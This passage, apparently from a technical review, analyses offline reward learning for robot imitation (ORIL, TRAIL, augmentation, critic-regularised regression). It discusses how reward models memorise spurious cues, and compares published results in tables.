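3. Take the same frames undistorted, add a batch from half B, and score all of them with the reward model.
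4. Update the policy by offline reinforcement learning, using the scores as rewards.

The reward for an action is the score of the frame that follows it. A slightly older copy of the reward model scores the frames, and the reward model and policy use separate image encoders. Żołna and colleagues also tried finishing the reward model first and then labelling the whole dataset. Agents trained this way performed about as well, and this order lets people inspect the rewards before a policy learns from them.

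The full method also corrects the loss for successes hidden among the unlabelled episodes (positive-unlabelled learning). Another version instead constrains the model so that it can't distinguish expert episodes from others by their first ten frames. The version that matters most here uses only augmentation and the split, which the paper calls generic regularisation.

### What the split guards against

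A network that can memorise expert frames can also memorise unlabelled frames. If it trains on all the unlabelled episodes and then labels those same episodes, it may simply return its training labels, which could be assigned without a network: 1 for every expert frame and 0 for everything else, including successful unlabelled episodes.

The reward model never trains on half B, so it scores those frames using what it learned from other episodes. A successful lift in half B can therefore get a high score. Żołna and colleagues tried a few alternatives and found this simple split enough to prevent "overconfident reward estimates".

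The split stops the model from repeating memorised labels for half B, but it doesn't stop the model from recognising individual demonstrations. The blue-cube model from the worked example would still give new episodes the same low score in either half. ORIL also trains on the whole expert set and then scores that same set. Of the two generic measures, only augmentation addresses the recognition of individual demonstrations.

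Successes in half A are also still a problem, because the loss has pushed their scores towards 0 and the policy learns from both halves. It would be fairer to train two models and have each label the data that the other trained on. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues later did this in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020), splitting the expert set as well as the unlabelled data.

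### Critic-regularised regression

ORIL's policy learner comes from Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Critic Regularized Regression*. It is behaviour cloning with a filter. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the value function $Q(s,a)$. The policy $\pi$ copies a stored action only if the critic rates it above the action that the policy would have chosen:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[f(s,a)\log \pi(a\mid s)\big],\qquad f(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } Q(s,a)>Q(s,\pi(s))\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

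Here $D$ is all the stored data, expert and unlabelled. If $f$ were always 1, this would be plain behaviour cloning. A softer version replaces the yes-or-no filter with a weight that grows exponentially with the difference between the two $Q$ values.

The filter suits offline data because the policy imitates only actions recorded in the dataset. A more conventional learner moves its policy towards the action the critic rates highest. Offline, that action is often missing from the dataset, so the critic's estimate of its value may be badly wrong.

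The same design makes the policy tolerant of a poor reward model. If the critic values a stored action at 12 and the policy's own choice at 10, the policy copies the stored action. Halving every reward would change these values to 6 and 5, and the policy would still copy it, because only their order matters. Even if the filter passed actions at random, the policy would still be cloning behaviour from a random subset of the data, which can produce a decent policy.

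Other learners can do much worse with learned rewards. Żołna and colleagues tried an offline version of GAIL with D4PG, a conventional learner, and its returns were close to zero. Konyushkova and colleagues compared D4PG with critic-regularised regression on ORIL's four robot-arm tasks. With true rewards, D4PG reached reasonable scores on two tasks and scored above zero on the others. With a learned reward, it failed on all four, while critic-regularised regression still did well. They suspect that this is because critic-regularised regression uses a cloning-like loss.

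The learner's design also affects results. *Critic Regularized Regression* used a single critic, and *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a tuned version did 20.8% worse without a second critic and 16.5% worse without layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network. These effects are similar in size to some of the differences between reward models below.

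### The demonstrations and the unlabelled data

The image-based experiments use a simulated Jaco arm working in a basket 20 centimetres square. The four tasks are Box (putting an object into a box), Insertion, Slide and Stack Banana. Images are 64 by 64 pixels, episodes last 400 steps, and the true reward is 1 at each step where the task is solved. Each task has 8,000 stored episodes. The expert sets contain 161 demonstrations for Box, 189 each for Insertion and Slide, and 298 for Stack Banana.

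These demonstrations are not separate recordings. Żołna and colleagues used the true rewards to find successful episodes in the stored data, gave each a 1 in 16 chance of joining the expert set, and then discarded the rewards. For every demonstration, about 15 similar successes therefore stayed in the unlabelled data. (The paper says that roughly a quarter of episodes succeeded. At those odds, though, 298 demonstrations imply nearly 4,800 successes, or about 60% of the Stack Banana episodes.)

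The other nine tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems such as walking, swimming and balancing a pole. Their inputs are joint angles and velocities, with no images. The unlabelled data are smaller, and so are the expert sets:

| Control task | Stored episodes | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fish swim | 200 | 1 |
| Cartpole swingup | 40 | 2 |
| Cheetah run | 300 | 3 |
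| Walker stand | 200 | 4 |
| Walker walk | 200 | 6 |
| Finger turn hard | 500 | 9 |
| Manipulator insert peg | 1,500 | 23 |
| Manipulator insert ball | 1,500 | 30 |
| Humanoid run | 3,000 | 53 |

Drawing the demonstrations and the unlabelled data from one pool keeps the experiment clean, but it makes the problem easier than the one most laboratories face. Usually the demonstrations are new, while much of the unlabelled data comes from old policies and scripts, perhaps recorded months earlier under different lights. The two sets don't differ in these ways here. The reward model can still memorise individual episodes, but the experiment can't show whether augmentation would stop it from using a bumped camera or a change of lighting to tell the sets apart.

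### Results on the arm

The most useful comparison is with *flat rewards*. This baseline trains no reward model. It gives 1 to every expert frame and 0 to every unlabelled frame, then runs the same policy learner. Like the fixed rule in the 2019 experiments, it stands in for a model that has memorised everything. The table gives average returns in the second half of training, over three runs, out of a possible 400:

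| | Box | Insertion | Slide | Stack Banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all the data | 158 | 146 | 103 | 210 |
| Cloning the demonstrations | 180 | 139 | 181 | 129 |
| Flat rewards | 302 | 100 | 58 | 208 |
| Generic regularisation | 303 | 241 | 173 | 232 |
| Full method | 305 | 260 | 214 | 257 |
| True rewards | 325 | 302 | 312 | 300 |

The full method outperformed both kinds of cloning on every task. It came close to the results with true rewards on Box but fell well short of them on Slide. The version with the early-frame constraint did slightly better than the full method on Insertion (266) and Slide (224), but scored only 178 on Stack Banana.

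The benefit of generic regularisation (augmentation and the split) varied widely across the four tasks. It closed about 70% of the gap between flat and true rewards on Insertion, 45% on Slide, 26% on Stack Banana and almost none on Box, where the gap was already small. On Slide, it did much better than flat rewards but no better than cloning the 189 demonstrations, which needs no reward model.

With the same 189 Insertion demonstrations, ORIL also improved as the number of unlabelled episodes grew, and eventually reached the expert's level. Cloning all the data did not improve as consistently. But the extra episodes train both the reward model and the policy, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them benefited.

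### Results with fewer than ten demonstrations

On the nine control tasks, ORIL beat both kinds of cloning on five, roughly matched cloning all the data on three, and lost on peg insertion. Cloning the demonstrations alone usually scored below 200 out of 1,000, which is unsurprising with so few episodes. With one demonstration of the swimming fish, ORIL scored 518 and cloning all the data scored 458, so the unlabelled swimming episodes were already good and the rewards raised the score modestly.

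Żołna and colleagues tested this by doubling the size of four of the datasets with episodes from poor policies. They left the expert sets unchanged.

| | ORIL, before | ORIL, after | Cloning, before | Cloning, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger turn hard | 406 | 446 | 250 | 200 |
| Fish swim | 518 | 448 | 458 | 349 |
| Humanoid run | 349 | 254 | 296 | 217 |
| Walker walk | 829 | 836 | 396 | 248 |

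ORIL maintained its performance on two tasks but lost 13% on the fish and 27% on the humanoid, where cloning lost about the same share. The walking result is the most impressive, because six demonstrations were enough for ORIL to pick useful behaviour out of data that were now mostly poor.

They also varied the number of demonstrations. In the main experiments, the expert set contained a tenth of the good episodes, defined as the top fifth by true reward. They then increased that share to a quarter and to all of the good episodes. Cloning the demonstrations worked better with more of them but never matched ORIL, which performed about equally well at all three sizes. They conclude that the reward model "can generalize well to unlabeled data" even from very few demonstrations.

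That reading is fair, but others are possible. The learner needs only the ranking of actions, so the reward model could have been much worse with few demonstrations without visibly affecting the returns. The test also changes two things at once, because moving all the good episodes into the expert set both adds demonstrations and removes those episodes from the unlabelled data, where the loss had been treating them as failures.

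### How much of this is due to augmentation

Żołna and colleagues take the poor results of flat rewards as evidence that a reward model needs regularisation. This seems right for Insertion and Slide, where flat rewards scored 141 and 115 points lower than generic regularisation with the same data and policy learner. The standard deviation across runs was 13 points or less. A reward model that had memorised its training data would have seriously hurt performance on those tasks.

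It is much harder to say what prevented this, because every trained reward model the paper reports used both augmentation and the split. The step from flat rewards to generic regularisation therefore introduces a trained network, augmentation and the split together. A network trained with neither augmentation nor the split might have stopped well short of full memorisation, in which case augmentation contributed less than the table suggests. Alternatively, augmentation may account for nearly all of the protection.

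The control tasks have the smallest expert sets, but they can't show whether augmentation helps when there are few demonstrations. The paper says that it augments all reward-model inputs as in the group's earlier adversarial work. However, the distortions in that work are mostly for images, and ORIL's algorithm listing mentions distorting only images. The paper doesn't specify any distortion for joint angles and velocities. So augmentation may have contributed little or nothing to the results that look most like success with very few demonstrations.

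Flat rewards are also an imperfect substitute for a memorising model. On Box they scored 302, practically the same as the full method, and a simple count shows how that can happen. With 161 demonstrations drawn at 1 in 16, there were about 2,600 successes among the 8,000 episodes. An opening frame looks much the same in every episode, so about 2% of such frames carry a reward of 1. A frame with the object in the box appears mainly in successes, and about 6% of those carry a 1. If the critic can't recognise individual recordings, it learns roughly these averages and rates the second kind of frame three times as high. The order is right even though nearly every successful frame has the wrong label. (Training batches contain proportionally more expert frames, which changes the averages but not their order.)

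So memorised rewards can still be useful if the critic doesn't memorise them too. It is unclear why this worked on Box and failed on Slide.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied a method similar to flat rewards. It keeps the true rewards on a small labelled set and gives all other data a reward of 0. On a maze task with 10,000 labelled expert steps, this method scored 82.7, compared with 83.1 when all the data had true rewards. Three methods that learned a reward or a success classifier each scored 0.0. Yu and colleagues suspect that the learned rewards generalised poorly from so few labels.

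In their analysis, zero rewards do little harm if the labelled and unlabelled data contain the same mixture of behaviour, because the zeros shrink all average rewards by the same factor and keep their order. Zeros can also help when there is a little excellent labelled data and a lot of mediocre unlabelled data, because the extra coverage outweighs the wrong labels. They hurt in a test with mediocre labelled data and random unlabelled data, where using the zeros gave 9.9 and ignoring the unlabelled data gave 28.7. ORIL's arm data are closer to the favourable cases, so the harm from flat rewards there may understate the damage a memorising model would do elsewhere.

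### A direct test of augmentation

The nearest thing to the missing comparison is in the group's earlier work on adversarial imitation. On the cube-lifting task, Żołna and colleagues ran two methods with and without augmentation: GAIL with a rule that ends the agent's episodes early, and their own method, which constrains what the discriminator may use. The figures are approximate and give the best reward in the first 12 hours of training:

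| Scene | Method | With augmentation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube only | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Cube only | Constrained discriminator | 155 | 165 |
| Two irrelevant blocks added | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Two irrelevant blocks added | Constrained discriminator | 180 | 10 |

Augmentation greatly improved the constrained method when irrelevant blocks were present, but made almost no difference when they were absent. With the blocks present, GAIL with augmentation reached 30 and the constraint without augmentation reached 10, but the two measures together reached 180. A laboratory that tried only augmentation on such a scene might wrongly conclude that it was of little use.

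This is evidence that augmentation matters for a robot's reward model. It is less certain that the result applies to ORIL, which trains its discriminator on a fixed dataset, because overfitting may build up differently when the discriminator trains against a changing agent. Taking the best reward of the first 12 hours also hides any later collapse.

### What happened when others ran ORIL

Konyushkova and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ORIL, reran it on the same four arm tasks with 181 to 371 demonstrations. They trained the reward model separately and chose its settings using annotated validation episodes. The overall pattern held, with ORIL clearly beating cloning, and flat rewards working on Box but doing worse than cloning on Insertion and Slide. But some ORIL reward models that classified frames poorly on Insertion still led to useful policies, so a policy's good return is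 weak evidence that the reward model generalises.

Reruns by other groups are less favourable. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, compared ways to label nine walking and running datasets, all with the same policy learner, implicit Q-learning. The totals cover all nine datasets and average ten runs:

| Source of rewards | 1 demonstration | 10 demonstrations |
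|---|---|---|
| 0 for all unlabelled data | 494.9 | 575.8 |
| ORIL | 588.5 | 618.3 |
| Optimal transport | 685.5 | 694.3 |
| True rewards | 692.4 | 692.4 |

ORIL's scores varied widely around their average. With one demonstration, it did slightly better than the true rewards on several datasets, but on one hopping dataset it scored 29.7, compared with 91.5 for the true rewards. Zero rewards did worse than ORIL overall, whereas Yu and colleagues found that they did better than learned rewards, so neither approach is always better.

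The winning method trains no reward model, so it has no reward network that could memorise the data. It matches each stored episode to a demonstration and gives higher rewards to states that are close to their counterparts. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the matching as "a soft correspondence map" between the two episodes. Even a cruder version, which uses the average distance to all the demonstration's states, scores a total of 661 across the nine datasets. So for joint measurements, a plain distance can do better than a trained classifier when there is one demonstration. Camera images are harder, because a distance between raw pixels would include differences in the blue cube as well as the red one.

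*Dual RL* (2023) also gave ORIL one demonstration. ORIL scored between −3.4 and 1.9 on eight datasets for a dexterous robot hand, where the expert scores were above 100, and zero on two kitchen datasets. The unlabelled data don't explain all of these failures, because cloning everything scored between 81 and 123 on the four hand datasets that mixed human and expert episodes. The paper partly attributes the failures of SMODICE, another method built on a discriminator, to how easily discriminators overfit in such high-dimensional tasks. Memorisation is a plausible explanation for ORIL's failure too, though the returns alone can't confirm it.

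A test on a physical robot went no better. *Discriminator-Guided Model-Based Offline Imitation Learning* (2022) tried to teach a robot to stand still, in one setting from 140 expert steps and 5,000 lower-quality steps. The robot could not keep its balance with ORIL or either kind of cloning.

Critics disagree about where ORIL is weak. *OLLIE* (2024) argues that the weakness is in the reward model, because rewards of this type are undefined away from the stored data and easily collapse to their upper or lower limit. It attributes this partly to the tanh function at the output. ORIL's reward model ends in a sigmoid, which flattens out in the same way.

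*Discriminator Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* instead objects to the reinforcement learning step, which it describes as extremely compute-intensive, unstable and sensitive to settings. The computing time seems manageable, at least on small problems. In timings by Luo and colleagues, ORIL took 30 minutes, compared with 20 for the same learner with true rewards. The worry about the reinforcement learning step itself has more support. In *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023), four ORIL variants with different reward formulas and training details performed almost alike, and all did worse than a method that replaces reinforcement learning with weighted cloning.

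### The missing experiment

Apart from the rerun on the arm tasks, these comparisons mostly use joint measurements, so they provide little evidence about cropping or colour shifts. An experiment could isolate the effect of augmentation by training ORIL's reward model on the arm images with both augmentation and the split, with each alone, and with neither. Slide and Insertion are the natural tasks to use because flat rewards did so badly on them. Expert sets of 5, 20, 80 and 189 episodes would range from a handful of demonstrations to the number Żołna and colleagues used.

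This test would take fairly little compute. The reward model can be trained separately, so a first round needs no policies, only 16 reward models per task for each random seed. The simulator can identify which of the remaining episodes succeeded, and some of the successful ones could serve as held-out expert episodes. If augmentation is what prevents memorisation, their scores should drop when it is removed, even with the split still in place, and should drop most with five demonstrations. If the scores barely change, the method's success is due to the split, the policy learner, or a network that would not have memorised so thoroughly anyway.

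## Cues that augmentation leaves in place

Neither augmentation nor a task-specific constraint on the discriminator was enough alone on the cube-lifting task with two irrelevant blocks, but together they brought the agent close to the maximum reward. The constraint is the core of Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning (TRAIL), which Żołna and colleagues proposed in 2019.

Augmentation makes individual images harder to recognise but leaves the layout of the blocks intact. The constraint stops the discriminator from using the layout, but without augmentation it can presumably still memorise individual images.

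### How much blur would hide a layout

Żołna and colleagues argue that general-purpose regularisation can't stop an ordinary discriminator from memorising the 100 starting layouts, because a useful reward model has to extract the red cube's position from the image. A distortion that hides the positions of the other two blocks will usually hide the red cube's position too.

A rough calculation shows how strong the distortion would have to be. Two irrelevant blocks have four coordinates between them, and the workspace is 35 centimetres square. Suppose the blocks can start anywhere and a distortion hides each coordinate to within δ centimetres either way. A new layout then matches, on average, about

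$$100\times\left(\frac{2\delta}{35}\right)^4$$

of the memorised ones. This reaches 1 when δ is about 5.5 centimetres. With that much uncertainty about the red cube, the model could hardly tell whether the gripper was holding it.

Using the layout also lowers the discriminator's loss by more as the agent improves. In the worked example, the model that attends to the red cube starts with a loss of 0.96. Once the agent lifts the cube as often and for as long as the expert does, the best this model can do is score every frame 0.5, and its loss rises to 1.39. The blue-cube model's loss stays at 0.02. The discriminator therefore depends increasingly on the irrelevant block, and the reward becomes less informative as the agent gets good at the task.

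To check that the layouts were the cue, Żołna and colleagues started the agent's training episodes from layouts in the demonstrations, so that layout no longer distinguished expert from agent. With the ordinary discriminator, the agent then performed much better than before, even though the evaluation still used new layouts. Anyone with a simulator can use this fix. On a real robot, somebody would have to put every object back by hand, and in stored recordings the starting layouts can no longer be changed.

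Making the layout harder for the discriminator to detect also helped. One baseline froze the discriminator's image-processing layers at their random starting values and trained only a tiny network on top. Combined with early stopping of the agent's episodes (described below), this baseline beat behaviour cloning on the cluttered scene, though TRAIL earned clearly more reward.

The extra blocks make the problem easy to see, but it also occurs in ordinary scenes. TRAIL reached the expert's level on four tasks with no deliberately added cue (lifting, stacking, stacking a banana and insertion), while the plain discriminator failed. The plain discriminator with early stopping did worse than TRAIL on every task and made no progress on insertion.

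### A gripper of a different colour

In another experiment, the gripper had a different colour in the expert's recordings than in the agent's, to imitate the scratches and wear a robot picks up after the demonstrations are recorded. This difference made the ordinary discriminator do worse on plain lifting, even with augmentation and a rule that stopped the agent's episodes after 100 steps. TRAIL did better than the human expert. With both the recoloured gripper and the extra blocks, TRAIL took longer to overtake behaviour cloning, and the ordinary discriminator made no progress.

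The augmentation already included random brightness, contrast and saturation, but it failed here, probably because these distortions change the whole image at once. A dark gripper in a brightened image is still darker than the table behind it, and a network can easily learn that comparison.

Żołna and colleagues treat the gripper and the layouts as one problem, spurious association, but enough demonstrations would remove only the layout cue. The layouts identify the expert only because there are few of them. With 10,000 demonstrations, the blur in the calculation above falls from 5.5 to about 1.75 centimetres. The gripper's colour would be just as good a cue after a million demonstrations, because every one of them would show it.

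### The causal argument

Żołna and colleagues write that research on causality suggests generic regularisation or augmentation alone cannot, in general, remove spurious associations. For example, if the expert's gripper is always dark, the recordings are consistent with the hypothesis that a dark gripper makes an episode good. Ruling out that hypothesis requires an assumption from outside the data.

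Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give a small example that makes this exact. Two yes-or-no features each predict a label, and the data come from two settings in equal amounts. The feature worth learning is the one whose relation to the label stays the same across settings. Here are two ways the data could have arisen:

| | Feature 1 agrees with the label | Feature 2 agrees with the label |
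|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 is reliable: first setting | 75% | 80% |
| Feature 1 is reliable: second setting | 75% | 90% |
| Feature 2 is reliable: first setting | 80% | 85% |
| Feature 2 is reliable: second setting | 70% | 85% |
| Pooled data, in both cases | 75% | 85% |

Pooling the settings makes the data from the two cases identical, including how often both features are right together. An algorithm that receives only the pooled inputs and labels therefore cannot tell which feature to trust, however much data it has. Lin and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity arises generally.

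Another test used images of coloured digits. A method that infers the settings itself scored 67% on test images when the digit's shape was the reliable feature, but 18% when colour was, because its built-in bias towards shape was correct only in the first case.

This is a strong argument against expecting a generic method to find the right feature, but a weaker one against augmentation, because the choice of distortion supplies outside information. For example, recolouring the gripper at random builds in the assumption that gripper colour doesn't matter.

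Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, work out when this helps. Their setting is linear regression with a hidden influence on both the inputs and the outcome. Here is a simple case. Let the outcome be $y=x_1+c$, where $x_1$ is the relevant feature and $c$ is hidden, and let a second feature $x_2$ be a copy of $c$. The variables $x_1$ and $c$ are independent with variance 1. Changing $x_2$ would do nothing to $y$, but ordinary regression gives it a weight of 1. If we add noise of variance $v$ to $x_2$ in training, its weight falls to

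$$\frac{1}{1+v}$$

which is 0.5 for $v=1$ and 0.1 for $v=9$. Adding noise to some third, unrelated feature leaves the weight at 1.

Akbar and colleagues prove more generally, for their linear model, that a distortion that leaves the outcome unchanged never worsens the estimate of the true effect. It improves the estimate exactly when it disturbs the spurious features. They recommend using such distortions generously. The proof assumes unlimited data, so the improvement does not come from reducing overfitting.

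Images add the difficulty of disturbing one thing without disturbing others. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, state the requirement as

$$\text{aug}\big(f(h_d,h_y)\big)=f\big(\text{do}(h_d),h_y\big)$$

Here $f$ is the process that produces an image, $h_d$ is the features that depend on the recording conditions, $h_y$ is the features that belong to the task, and $\text{do}(h_d)$ means changing $h_d$ at random in the world. Distorting the photograph must have the same effect as changing the scene and taking a new photograph. If the gripper's colour is the cue, repainting the gripper's pixels roughly meets this condition, but brightening the whole image does not.

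By this standard, a designer who knew about a cue could often remove it:

| Cue | Distortion that would remove it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Overall brightness, camera offset | Brightness changes, shifts | Distortions larger than the accidental difference |
| Gripper colour | Random recolouring of the gripper only | A mask of the gripper in every frame |
| Position of irrelevant blocks | Moving or erasing those blocks | Knowing which objects are irrelevant, and an image editor |
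| The operator's pauses or roundabout path | Changes of timing, for models that score clips | Knowing which parts of the motion are habit |
| A difference nobody has noticed | None that anyone can choose on purpose | Some other source of information |

Augmentation can remove some spurious cues. The distortions in the TRAIL experiments could not remove the layouts or the gripper colour, but targeted edits could have removed both. Augmentation's limit is the case in the last row.

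Ilse and colleagues offer some help with unnoticed differences. They train a classifier to identify the recording conditions from distorted images, test ten distortions one at a time, and keep those that most reduce its accuracy on held-back images. For a reward model, the classifier could be trained to distinguish expert from unlabelled episodes by their opening frames, before any task behaviour has begun, because using whole episodes would favour distortions that hide the task. This should catch a recoloured gripper but would miss memorised layouts, which don't help a classifier on episodes it hasn't trained on. Ilse and colleagues also warn that a chosen distortion may cover only some of the misleading features, or damage useful ones.

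### The TRAIL constraint

In TRAIL, the designer supplies two *constraining sets* of frames, one from the expert's episodes and one from the agent's, chosen so that they differ only in irrelevant features. Training then discourages the discriminator from telling the two sets apart, so the designer doesn't need to list the irrelevant cues.

For a batch of $N$ expert frames $s_E$ and $N$ agent frames $s_A$, let

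$$G(s_E,s_A)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log D(s_E^{(i)})+\log\left(1-D(s_A^{(i)})\right)$$

This is the usual objective with its sign reversed, so higher is better. With $\hat s_E$ and $\hat s_A$ as batches from the constraining sets, the discriminator maximises

$$G(s_E,s_A)-\mathbf{1}\left[\text{accuracy}(\hat s_E,\hat s_A)\ge\tfrac12\right]G(\hat s_E,\hat s_A)$$

Accuracy is the average of the share of expert constraining frames that score at least 0.5 and the share of agent constraining frames that score below 0.5. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the second term applies only while accuracy is at least one half, which is chance level. While it applies, the term pushes the discriminator to misclassify the constraining frames.

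Żołna and colleagues fill the constraining sets with the first ten frames of each episode, when the arm has barely moved. In the worked example, the blue cube looks the same in frame 5 as in frame 300, so the two terms cancel on average for a model that uses only the blue cube, and memorising layouts gains nothing. That model's objective per pair of frames is −0.02 + 0.02 = 0. The model that attends to the red cube gives all early frames 0.33, so its accuracy is exactly a half and the second term stays active. Its objective is −0.96 + 1.51 = 0.55, which means the constraint has reversed the order of the two models.

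The discriminator's scores changed as this predicts. On the cluttered lifting task, there had been a wide gap between the scores of training and held-out demonstrations, but under TRAIL the two groups scored about the same throughout training. These scores are better evidence than the agent's reward because they measure generalisation directly.

Any number of frames from 1 to 20 worked on the two tasks tested, and performance declined gradually beyond 20. Frames from a robot moving at random, recorded in both the expert's and the agent's setting, worked about as well as early frames. Early frames are the default because the random-movement option requires new recordings and access to the expert's original setup.

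The method's main assumption is that the constraining frames contain nothing about the task. Suppose the expert always starts with the gripper above the cube, while the agent starts from a random pose. The constraint would then teach the discriminator to ignore useful information about how close the gripper is to the cube. A similar problem may explain why the early-frame version of ORIL did much worse than the full method on Stack Banana, though the paper doesn't test this.

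Constraining sets built from the first ten frames also miss cues that appear later. If the operator's hand enters the picture at the end of each demonstration to press a stop button, those frames don't show it, so the discriminator can still use it. Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that constraining sets may be hard or impossible to build when the difference between expert and agent changes over time, but say that sets capturing only some of the irrelevant features should still help.

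The constraint tests the discriminator only on early frames, so a flexible network could satisfy it by ignoring the layout while the arm is at its starting position, and still use the layout in later frames. The held-out scores suggest this didn't happen on the lifting task, but a larger network or a smaller expert set might make it more likely.

### Stopping the agent's episodes early

In adversarial imitation, a successful agent produces frames that look like the expert's, but the discriminator must still label them as the agent's. *Actor early stopping* avoids many of these frames by ending the agent's episodes before success or soon after it. In a cube-lifting task, for example, lifted cubes then stay rare in the agent's data and common in the expert's, so they remain a useful cue.

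Żołna and colleagues compared three rules for stopping an episode on tasks that involved lifting a cube, putting it in a box and stacking it. Stopping based on the true reward worked best, but it requires the information that the reward model is supposed to supply. Stopping after a fixed 50 steps worked well on some tasks but not others, and results on stacking depended heavily on the number of steps. Their adaptive rule, which ends an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above its median for the episode so far for ten steps in a row, reached human performance on all three tasks.

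The adaptive rule works only if the discriminator still responds to progress. A discriminator that has memorised the blue cube gives nearly the same score in every frame. Its score never rises clearly above the median, so the rule may not stop successful episodes when it is most needed. That would fit the results with irrelevant blocks, where early stopping and augmentation together still reached only about 30. Early stopping cannot be used on stored data, so successes in the unlabelled set need a correction to the loss instead.

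### Editing objects and backgrounds

Image editors now make it practical to change one object in a photograph and leave the rest alone. Most of the evidence on training with such edits comes from policies rather than reward models. *Improving Robotic Manipulation Robustness via NICE Scene Surgery* (Pakdamansavoji, Pourkeshavarz et al., 2025) replaces, restyles or removes non-target objects in existing recordings. Training on the edited recordings raised success among distracting objects by 11% on average. *RoboAug* (2026) reports a success rate of 54.0% across 170 unseen backgrounds on one task, against 36.8% for an earlier editing method. With ten distracting objects, it still succeeded 90% of the time, while the earlier method fell from 80% to 55%.

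These methods still depend on someone's judgement about what matters to the task. *Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning* (2026) distorts the task-relevant and irrelevant parts of the image separately. People choose the relevant region and its distortions by hand, and the paper leaves automating the choice of distortions to future work.

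*Scaling Robot Learning with Semantically Imagined Experience* (2023) reports an early test on something close to a reward model, a model that judged whether a robot had put an object into a drawer. The model had trouble with cluttered drawers because the clutter could look like the target. Fine-tuning it on edited versions of 22,764 episodes, far more than a set of five, made it more reliable on the hard cases, and adding more edits improved it further.

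*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most extensive use of edits to train a reward model. An image generator alters successful recordings by changing the background, adding or removing irrelevant objects, recolouring objects other than the target, or partly covering the view. Each edited frame keeps the original's progress value, as label-preserving augmentation requires. When the model compares a frame with its edited copy, the correct answer is zero progress. Other edits turn successes into failures, for example by emptying the gripper.

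The next table shows how robots performed after training on rewards from four versions of the model. "History" means the model also receives earlier frames from the same attempt.

| Version of the reward model | Simulated tasks, success | Real insertions out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| No edits, no history | 72.2% | 46 |
| Edits | 80.6% | 50 |
| History | 75.1% | 67 |
| Edits and history | 86.8% | 71 |

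The edits added about 8 points in simulation without history and 12 with it, but only four more insertions out of 80 on the real robot. Every version with edits used both the harmless changes and the synthetic failures, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from removing spurious cues. Xu and colleagues also trained each reward model only once.

The offline scores are less encouraging for the harmless edits. On episodes with such edits, the new model without history ordered frames slightly less accurately than an older reward model (0.906 against 0.939, where 1 is perfect). With history, it scored 0.958. The two models differ in more than their use of these edits, so this isn't a clean comparison either.

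Editing can also introduce a new cue. Every failure in the training set is an edited frame, so traces left by the image generator are correlated with failure. The harmless edits reduce this problem because they leave similar traces on successes. When the expert set is small, the expert and unlabelled frames should get the same edits, just as they should get the same simpler distortions.

### Contrastive training

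*Contrastive training* teaches an image encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a short list of features, to give similar features to two distorted copies of the same image and different features to other images. Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2024), in *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning*, add it to adversarial imitation for cases where the expert's videos have different lighting or colours from the agent's scene. For two copies $i$ and $j$ of the same short sequence of images, with features $z_i$ and $z_j$, the extra loss is

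$$-\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\eta)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\eta)}$$

where sim measures similarity, $\eta$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between features, and $k$ runs over all the other copies in the batch.

With 100 expert episodes and a difference in lighting, the agent trained with augmentation and a contrastive loss reached a return of 895. The same basic method with the same augmentation but no contrastive loss reached 65. With a broader visual difference, the returns were 509 and 206, but results varied so much between runs that this gap is less certain.

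The choice of distortion was critical. Random brightness changes worked when lighting was the difference. A broad mixture that also included colour changes, crops and flips did poorly, as did training without augmentation. This is consistent with the proof by Akbar and colleagues that extra distortions do no harm, because the proof covers only distortions that leave the outcome unchanged. A vertical flip, which swaps floor and ceiling, is not one of them. The proof also does not cover whether training converges in a reasonable time.

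Giammarino and colleagues also found that distorting the images during discriminator updates made training unstable, whereas Żołna and colleagues found such distortion essential. This may be because the discriminator in Żołna and colleagues' method, TRAIL, learns directly from images, while the one in Giammarino and colleagues' method receives features from an encoder already trained with augmentation.

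Contrastive training probably does little about irrelevant blocks. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma et al., 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, training on distorted pairs recovers exactly the information that the distortions leave unchanged. If the distortions change only brightness, that information includes the blue cube's position. The loss may even make the encoder record the position more precisely, because the position helps distinguish images from different episodes. To remove this cue, contrastive training would need copies with the blue cube moved or erased.

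### Several settings, or a person who can point

Differences between recording sessions can also supply the missing information. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) penalises a discriminator if rescaling its output for one particular setting would improve it. Relying on a feature triggers the penalty only if that feature's relation to success changes between settings. If half the demonstrations used a dark gripper and half a light one, such a penalty might teach the discriminator to ignore gripper colour.

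On four simulated walking and running tasks, with 10 expert trajectories and joint measurements as inputs, the penalty helped GAIL. With one policy learner, it raised the return on a four-legged walker from 2,163 to 4,291, about the expert's level. On a simple navigation task, the penalised versions beat the unpenalised one in 16 of 32 comparisons, although the paper reports a consistent benefit. Ovinnikov and Buhmann also argue that the method doesn't need labels for the settings. The example from Lin and colleagues shows that pooled data without such labels isn't enough, in general, to identify the stable feature, so it seems wise to record which session each episode came from.

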